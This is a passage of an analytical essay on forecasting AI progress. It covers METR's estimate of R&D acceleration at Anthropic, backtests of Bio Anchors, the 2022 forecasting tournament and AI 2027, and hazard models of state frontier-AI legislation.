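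gain this year = 10 × (1 + 0.2n) / (1 + dn)

| Year | No rise in difficulty (d = 0) | Difficulty keeps pace (d = 0.2) | Difficulty rises twice as fast (d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 120 | 118.6 |
| 3 | 136.4 | 130 | 126.4 |
| 4 | 153.7 | 140 | 133.9 |
| 5 | 174.4 | 150 | 141.0 |

A trend forecaster in year 3 averages the last three gains and extends that average to year 5. If research doesn't get harder, this forecast is 160.7, almost 14 points too low. If difficulty rises twice as fast as AI's help, the forecast is 3 points too high. It is exactly right only in the middle column, where AI's help and the rising difficulty cancel out, so a constant rate of progress doesn't prove that AI isn't helping.

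A state-based forecaster would do better here, but only with good estimates of both 0.2 and d, which are hard to get from scores. After two years the three columns differ by less than 4 points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide.

Some researchers have tried to estimate AI's help directly. Anthropic reported that its code output in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa worked out what this would mean for researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard formula from economics gives

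8^0.5 = 2.83

so each researcher would be 2.83 times as productive. Other standard formulas gave between 2.3 and 2.9. If coding and other work were always needed in fixed proportions, eight times as much code would have been impossible without waste, because the other half of the work would have limited the increase to a doubling.

The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because experiments need computing power too. If progress depended equally on researchers and computation, and only the researchers' contribution had grown, the same formula would reduce 2.83 to about 1.7.

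### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly two and a half people's working time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR relied on the company's records and didn't test the unreleased models itself.

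Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new pace is about 29 points a year on METR's chart, which implies an old pace of about 15. A single trend line through the whole period since March 2024 would give a little over 20 points a year, well below the current pace.

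Doubling the pace of progress is a larger change than it may seem, because the index rises steadily while the inputs behind it grow exponentially. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) instead measures progress by effective compute. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year at the old pace, it would grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year at twice that pace.

The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4.

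Based on everything they had seen, most of METR's staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. How far this carries over to other work is unclear. Naam notes that OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly on the company's own research tasks than benchmark trends implied.

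Many people had expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff therefore don't seem to have been trying to find a doubling.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, or about 11 of the 14 extra index points a year, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

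The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the public evidence for it is thin. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and some may have been influenced by a productive week. The polls could still be consistent with a doubled pace. If AI makes 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long. The unchanged work might include waiting for training runs to finish.

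In the interviews, one researcher said that AI had made it worthwhile to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to implement, while another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. More staff would speed up progress even without help from AI, but only for as long as the company could keep expanding its workforce. If progress again depended equally on people and computation, tripling the number of researchers would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.7, as much as the gain in productivity that Kwa estimated. Sales of better models may pay for the extra staff, though, so hiring can be part of a slower feedback loop.

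METR had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

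Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. It also said that Anthropic's public August report, which put the speed-up of the company's research below a factor of two, understated the acceleration. The disclosure and the criticism make it less likely that METR simply repeated what the company wanted people to believe, but they don't let anyone check the 80%.

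### The catch-up explanation

Anthropic's speed-up in 2025 may only have repeated OpenAI's in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread of short posts, examines each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's models accounted for a rough doubling of the frontier's pace in 2024, when Anthropic's models showed no speed-up. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, even with the unreleased models left out.

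If AI's help had doubled the pace of the whole field on top of the earlier doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. It isn't, and each company sped up only once. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up. People usually credit it to training models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Nostalgebraist asks why the second speed-up shouldn't have the same cause, arriving a year later.

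METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives some support to the idea that part of Anthropic's speed-up was catching up. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. OpenAI, which also relies heavily on coding agents, shows little sign of a second speed-up. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while the public frontier rose by 16.9 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the index may differ.

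But the dates don't fit the catch-up explanation well. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's pace changed. The explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reasoning training long after starting it, which outsiders can't check. It also explains late 2025 better than 2026. METR accepts that other causes were important at first, and thinks AI's share has grown since.

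### One jump, one change of pace, or a rising rate

Part of the speed-up could also be a jump. In the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was the only model clearly above the trend, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computation for it, bringing forward progress it would otherwise have made later. More recent models have made a pure jump less likely. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration before METR added the newest unreleased models and got 1.9. However, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits well.

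These explanations are all consistent with the past year's progress, but they imply different forecasts for the next year. The table assumes an old pace of 15 points a year. Its last row also uses the 20% yearly increase from the small feedback model, which is only an illustration.

| Explanation | Anthropic's gain from October 2026 to October 2027 |
|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | 15 points |
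| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | about 25 points |
| A single lasting change of pace, such as catching up | 29 points |
| Feedback that raises the pace by 20% a year | about 35 points |

If both scores are as uncertain as Gemini 3 Pro's, the gain between them is uncertain by about 5 points either way. In a year, forecasters should be able to tell whether Anthropic has returned to its old pace, but may still be unable to tell a single change of pace from feedback. Epoch AI had the same trouble with the earlier acceleration. It tested several curves on data from 2023 onwards by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across three of its four measures, but several steadily steepening curves also did well.

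Evidence about the causes could settle the question sooner than more scores. If using AI speeds up AI development, the pace should rise at other developers as they use AI more, and it should fall if a company takes coding agents away from its researchers. A company could test this by removing the agents from a few teams for a month. Anthropic's records may already allow a similar comparison, because its teams started using AI at different times, but the company would have to publish them. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

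## How dated forecasts compare with what happened

Anyone who runs a backtest already knows the answers and may tune the method to them without meaning to. Published forecasts with dates are a stricter test, but the best-known ones give dates for AGI, which hasn't arrived. Graders have therefore mostly checked their intermediate predictions, such as how much companies would spend, how fast algorithms would improve and what scores models would reach by a given month.

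### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report, usually called Bio Anchors, on when someone would train transformative AI. She meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs the same amount, using the methods of the day. She then estimated how soon better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make such a training run feasible.

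Cotra's method starts from a present indicator, the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, and takes its growth rates from history. Neither source gives the amount of computation that transformative AI needs, because nobody has measured it, so she used a weighted average of several guesses. The largest guess, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2053.

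Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared the growth rates in Tom Davidson's later version of the model with Epoch AI's estimates of the actual rates. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected the data-centre boom. But they had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. They put the rate at about 30% a year, while the later estimate is about 200%, meaning the same hardware achieves three times as much each year. They had also ignored the growing length of training runs, though this mattered less.

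Suppose that hardware computation grows 3.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, and that the largest training runs are 12 powers of ten short of the requirement. The time needed to close the gap is

years = 12 / log₁₀(3.6 × a)

where a is the yearly gain from algorithms as a multiple, so that 30% is 1.3 and 200% is 3.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
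|---|---|---|
| 30% (Cotra's assumption) | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| 68% (the main paper she used) | 6.1-fold | 15.3 |
| 200% (the later estimate) | 10.8-fold | 11.6 |

Underestimating algorithmic progress alone delays the forecast date by about six years. Cotra and Davidson also expected hardware computation to grow more slowly than it did. Alexander puts the total growth they expected, from hardware and algorithms together, at 3.6-fold a year, which equals the actual growth from hardware alone. At that rate, the gap takes almost 22 years to close, ten more than at the corrected rates. The error about algorithms accounts for between six and eight and a half of those ten years, depending on which error is corrected first.

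### Where the 30% came from

The 68% in the table comes from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate of 30% a year, which is a halving every 32 months. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once.

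Cotra's adjustment accounts for 2.6 of the six years in the table, and her choice of series accounts for the other 3.7. She forecast progress at the frontier, which is a hard task, from the record of progress in matching a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy one. Later research found that algorithms improve about ten times as fast on some tasks as on others, and that they improve fastest on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain.

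Cotra also warned readers that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist pointed to this admission in an early critique, although his main objection was about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after Cotra, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that treating such rates as single fixed numbers made the model overconfident. With a range of 30% to 200%, the dates in the table would have spread over six years, and Cotra could have seen where more research would help most.

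The 200% figure is an estimate. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, which would close the gap in nine years, but it is very uncertain. We can be fairly confident that Cotra's rate was too low, but we are much less sure by how much.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation: social pressure had more or less settled the final date beforehand. If Cotra had got the algorithms right, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. Readers can't rule this out from the published report. In 2022 she did move her own median earlier, to 2040, so the date wasn't fixed, but by then earlier dates had also become more respectable.

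### The requirement and the unresolved date

According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* makes the same correction in more detail and finds that the new growth rates account for only part of the change in the forecast, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest comes from a new estimate of how close existing systems are. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes about a million times more effective compute. If the AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, the total requirement falls from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone brings the date to 2032, and the two changes together bring it to late 2028. (The headline of "around 2030" is an average over three scenarios.) But the 2.5% is a judgement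 within a range of 1% to 10% and, by the update's own account, is hard to ground in data.

The amount of computing that transformative AI is assumed to need is still the least tested part of these forecasts. Experience has ruled out some guesses. Cotra based one anchor on the idea that an AI able to plan over seconds might be enough, but AI now does most tasks of that length and hasn't transformed the economy. Dropping that anchor changes the forecast little, since Alexander finds that the most plausible one, a brain-sized system that plans over hours or days, gives almost the same date as the weighted average. He can't tell whether the match is due to good design or luck.

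The forecast of AGI itself can't be checked yet. Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. A median of 2053 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so an earlier arrival wouldn't by itself contradict it. But Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecast, so it will have missed badly if AGI arrives around 2030. Cotra will look better than most of her critics if it arrives in 2045.

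### A tournament in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts over four months and tried to persuade each other. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, and 89 were experts in AI, catastrophic risks or other fields. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

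Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared some of their answers with the inputs to a model that Epoch AI published in 2023. That model works like Bio Anchors, except that it gets the requirement from a scaling law for language models rather than from biology. She also ran the model with the panel's inputs instead of Epoch AI's.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
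| Yearly gain from algorithms | 23% to 58% | 41% to 70% | 62% to 347% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The difference in spending growth separated the dates most, and the difference in algorithms almost as much. Epoch AI's column is a later estimate made with more data, not the outcome. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its figure for spending growth to between 146% and 246% a year, when it began using the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. After this and other revisions, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2025. It didn't arrive by then, but because the model gave that only a 10% chance, the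 miss is weak evidence against the forecast.

The answers about the cost of training in 2024 are the easiest to check. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and so must have trained largely in 2024. If that is right, the superforecasters' median was about 11 times too low and the experts' about seven times. Rising from $60 million in 2023 to $400 million two years later would mean growth of about 2.6-fold a year, or 160%, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's revised range and far above the panel's range.

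### What the panel got wrong

The forecasters' written reasons help explain the error in their spending forecasts. Most of the lower estimates, including one team's median, came from multiplying the cost of current projects by a modest amount. One team noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that, on the older trend, the largest training run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. They concluded that the trend had ended. Others expected investors to cut back, or developers to run short of training text.

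For spending, it is hard to tell whether the panel stayed too close to the present or assumed too slow a rate of growth. If costs have been flat for a few years, extending the recent trend gives almost the same forecast as assuming no change. The forecasters who followed Cotra expected fast growth to resume until company budgets limited it, and they were closer. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 but not announced it by the time the tournament closed, so the panel's view of current costs left out the most important new model.

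The growth rates are weaker evidence of an error than the 2024 figures, because Hadshar had to infer them from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they are averages over 26 years. Spending that grew 2.5-fold a year for less than three years and then stopped growing would also average 10% a year over the whole period. Someone could therefore have expected the present boom and still have given an answer that implies slow growth.

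On algorithms, the tournament asked about the same image-recognition measure that had misled Cotra. Some forecasters extended the 44-fold gain at its old pace, which added another factor of 8.7 by the end of 2024. Others predicted slower progress, either because such fast progress usually falls back towards the average or because nobody was submitting new entries to the public leaderboard. These forecasters may have been right about the measure, since the official figure will hardly move if researchers lose interest in matching AlexNet with less compute, whatever happens to language models. But their answers were poor inputs for a forecast of frontier AI, and they don't independently confirm Cotra's low rate, because both relied on the same few data points.

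The panel's slow growth forecasts also can't explain why it thought transformative AI was unlikely. Epoch AI's model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' own inputs, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65% from the model. The direct question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, and many forecasters presumably doubted that enough computation would lead to that.

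Large surveys of AI researchers have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. In the later survey, the median for full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. It's doubtful that most respondents were extrapolating, so it may not make sense to ask whether they used the wrong rate.

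### A survey with known outcomes

The results differ for short-range questions. The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI reviewed with the survey's organizers, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict results for the end of that year. The typical forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, a gain of 26 points from the starting score of 62%. The actual gain was 19 points.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice as high as forecast, so the same forecasters were too pessimistic about sales and too optimistic about a benchmark in the same year. A general habit of staying near the present or underrating growth can't explain both errors. Benchmark scores also had a ceiling, partly because some of the tests were faulty, while revenue had no apparent limit.

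On SWE-bench, the crowd did about as well as the formula behind Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast of 87%. Survey respondents could also have considered news, rumours and the new reasoning models, yet their forecast was one percentage point further from the actual result. This gives no evidence that judgement adds much, though one benchmark is too little to show that it adds nothing.

### AI 2027

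Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a much more detailed forecast on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence in the course of 2027. The scenario drew on trend extrapolations, war games, comments from experts and experience of working at OpenAI. In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. An uneventful 2027 would therefore refute the story without necessarily refuting what they believed. (Alexander is the same person who graded Bio Anchors, and so had already put his name to a rival forecast, though the figures in his scorecard are Epoch AI's.)

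The AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the scenario, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion two months later, in June. It got there in October, after six months, so on a simple count the pace was about a third.

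| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative details held up better. For example, it predicted that coding agents would change programmers' work while agents for ordinary consumers would struggle to find users. Its worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench, where the score was 72% when the scenario was published and rose 2.5 points by the middle of the year instead of the expected 13.

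The accuracy of the forecast for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version is checked. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the forecasters' timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one on their published graph, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the graph in April 2025 would have expected faster progress than occurred.

People who grade their own forecasts can choose flattering measures, so it counts in the group's favour that they chose a harsh one. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged by category instead. They also published a spreadsheet of the grades. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the scenario had placed in August had essentially happened by the end of September, roughly a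 month late. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of 83%, which is not very far from the group's own grade.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace at which events have followed it gives a new forecast. The scenario's year of takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. This is a form of trend forecasting that uses a scenario instead of a straight line, and it assumes that events will keep lagging behind the scenario by the same proportion. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it put the takeoff later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

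### Later grades

By August 2026 progress seemed to be catching up with the predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It is reasonable to retire predictions whose date has passed, but the new percentage isn't directly comparable with the old one.

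The scenario did worse on politics than on technology. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this hadn't happened. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right, since the ECI showed a gap of four months. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no rise, although they suspect it was a poor choice.

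The assessment changed abruptly in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, which implies a speed-up due to AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a speed-up of this size was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

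AI's help to research had been one of the measures furthest behind schedule in both earlier gradings. Real progress can't account for all of this reversal. Early in 2026 the group marked the measure down mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. In November they raised their estimate of how much it was helping by then because of METR's report. If METR's figure is too high, reality may still be behind the scenario. The grade depends on an estimate of AI's current help to research, which is one of the hardest things about AI to measure.

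### Forecasts that keep moving

The same group's forecast dates got later over 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was still January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

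Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something, but the reasons for the April change show which parts were shaky. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to four because of METR's newer measurements. He also cut the task length that an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which is roughly a third of the total shift. The required task length was an assumption, and nobody could measure the equivalent requirement for Bio Anchors.

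In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that he had underestimated what AI could already do. He had expected it to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's measure suggests when the results are easy and cheap to check. The ratio now looks closer to 20, and he thinks it could be well over 100. If task length doubles every four months, the difference between four and 20 equals about nine months of progress, an error that a better estimate of the growth rate would not have corrected.

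After METR's report, everyone in the AI Futures group expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat lower than 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027. He complains that many of the forecast revisions are late responses to evidence that people should have taken seriously months earlier. If he is right, the forecasters erred by updating too slowly rather than by having the wrong model.

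These will be among the first prominent forecasts of very advanced AI to reach their dates, but the results may not settle much. Suppose that AI able to automate all white-collar work has not arrived by the end of 2027. A forecaster who gave it a 35% chance will have assigned that outcome 65%, compared with 35% for a forecaster who gave it a 65% chance, so the result favours the first by less than two to one. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do, the result will not show who was right.

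## Whether governance can be forecast in the same way

A model can score 150 or 151 on an index, but most facts about AI governance are binary, such as whether a governor signs a bill, whether a legal duty applies, or whether a company has promised to pause. These facts can stay the same for years and then change in a day, so forecasters rarely have a trend to extrapolate.

Governments can also scale back AI laws. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Colorado enacted the first general state law on AI in 2024 and has since replaced it with a narrower one. The frontier capability score can't fall, because it changes only when a better model beats the record.

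People also react to forecasts about governance, and their reactions can change the outcome. If companies expect the European Union (EU) to postpone a deadline, they have less reason to prepare for it, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponing it. A forecast that a bill will pass can also rally its opponents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes governments and companies as evolving together, each adapting to the other. Capability forecasts can influence investment, but they don't change an existing model's test score.

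### Present indicators and past rates

Someone forecasting governance from its present state can start with the laws in force, pending bills, party control and company promises. Committees studying AI show activity at an earlier stage. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 31 US states had such committees, and argues that they play a key role in shaping legislation.

Readiness indices are less useful here. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* (2024) ranks countries by how well prepared their governments are to use AI in public services, not by how willing they are to regulate it. The United States came first, although Congress had passed no general law on AI.

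Forecasters who prefer history usually start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. The counts in the table come from Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016), *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025). FPF counts only bills that could affect private companies' AI.

| Bills | Introduced | Passed | Share |
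|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, all subjects, 2001 to 2015 | nearly 70,000 | 2,513 | 3.6% |
| States, related to AI, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| States, related to AI, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| States, affecting private-sector AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) gives a figure of over 30% for state bills on all subjects. A forecaster could therefore start from anywhere between 4% and 30%, depending on which past bills seem most similar.

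Counts of laws show a trend, but extending it hasn't worked well recently. The number of state AI laws rose by 45% from 2024 to 2025, to 144, and another 45% rise would bring it to 209 in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 by 1 July, slightly behind the pace of 2025, and most legislatures had finished for the year by then. The two sources count laws differently, but a forecast of no change from 144 looks much closer than 209.

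Two other historical methods are the study of policy diffusion and the study of institutional lineage. Researchers who study policy diffusion examine whether a state becomes more likely to adopt a law after other states have done so. Political scientists have worked on this since at least Jack Walker's 1969 paper on how innovations spread among American states, which *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) cites. Researchers who study institutional lineage examine which earlier rule a law's drafters copied and what happened to that rule.

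### The chance of adoption in a given year

A discrete-time hazard model combines present conditions with earlier adoptions. The hazard, h, is the chance that a state adopts a law this year, given that it hasn't already:

h = σ(a + b·x + c·z)

Here σ is the same S-curve as in the benchmark formulas, x is a present condition such as party control, and z is the number of states that had adopted the law before the year began. Each state contributes one observation a year until it adopts the law and leaves the data. If c is zero, earlier adoptions don't help predict new ones once we know the present conditions. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used this kind of model in 1990 to study state lotteries, and found that states were more likely to start one if their neighbours already had.

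A positive c shows that the number of past adoptions matters, but not that their order does. A state-based forecaster could also call "two states already have this law" a present fact, just as some forecasters treat the rate of progress as part of the state.

We can try the model on frontier-AI laws, which require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California adopted one on 29 September 2025 and New York on 19 December 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. In late October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only these three. The table starts in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill. It separates the states where Democrats held the governorship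 and both legislative chambers from the rest.

| Year | Democratic-controlled states without a law | Adoptions | Other states without a law | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| 2025 | 15 | 2 | 35 | 0 |
| 2026 | 14 | 1 | 34 | 0 |

Across all states, there were three adoptions in 148 state-years, a hazard of 2% per year. Democratic-controlled states had all three in 46 state-years, a hazard of 6.5%, and the other states had none in 102. If party control made no difference, the chance of all three adoptions falling in Democratic-controlled states would have been about 3%.

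To test for an effect of history, we can hold party control fixed and compare the years before and after the first laws. In 2024 and 2025, when no state had a law at the start of the year, Democratic-controlled states had a hazard of 2 in 32, or 6.3%. In 2026, when two states had one, the hazard was 1 in 14, or 7.1%. The two hazards are almost the same, but the uncertainty is very large. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the two earlier laws on the odds of adoption runs from a factor of 0.1 to a factor of 14.

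The result also depends on the length of the periods. New York acted less than 12 weeks after California, but the yearly table treats the two as simultaneous. In quarterly data up to September 2026, Democratic-controlled states had one adoption in the 113 state-quarters before any state had a law and two in the 56 afterwards, so the later hazard is four times as high. This increase is consistent with diffusion, but California's law could have influenced only the New York governor's decision to sign, because the legislature had already passed the bill in June 2025, before California's law existed.

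If each of the 13 remaining Democratic-controlled states has a 6.5% chance of adopting such a law in 2027, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. This estimate ignores changes of control in the November 2026 elections and assumes that the states decide independently.

### The frontier-AI laws, in hindsight

The three state laws are one of four recent cases where we can ask what each method would have predicted. All four are well known because something changed. We chose them afterwards, which leaves out the deadlines governments kept and the promises companies didn't change, so the cases illustrate the methods but don't test them.

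At the end of 2025, a forecaster who assumed no change would have predicted that no third state would act in 2026. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes safety advocates as seemingly ready to take a year off from big political fights. Applying the adoption rate per state from 2024 and 2025 to the 14 remaining Democratic-controlled states gives a 59% chance of at least one more adoption, and only a 6% chance for Illinois. However, a forecaster using this rate would have had to choose party control as the relevant condition after seeing only two laws.

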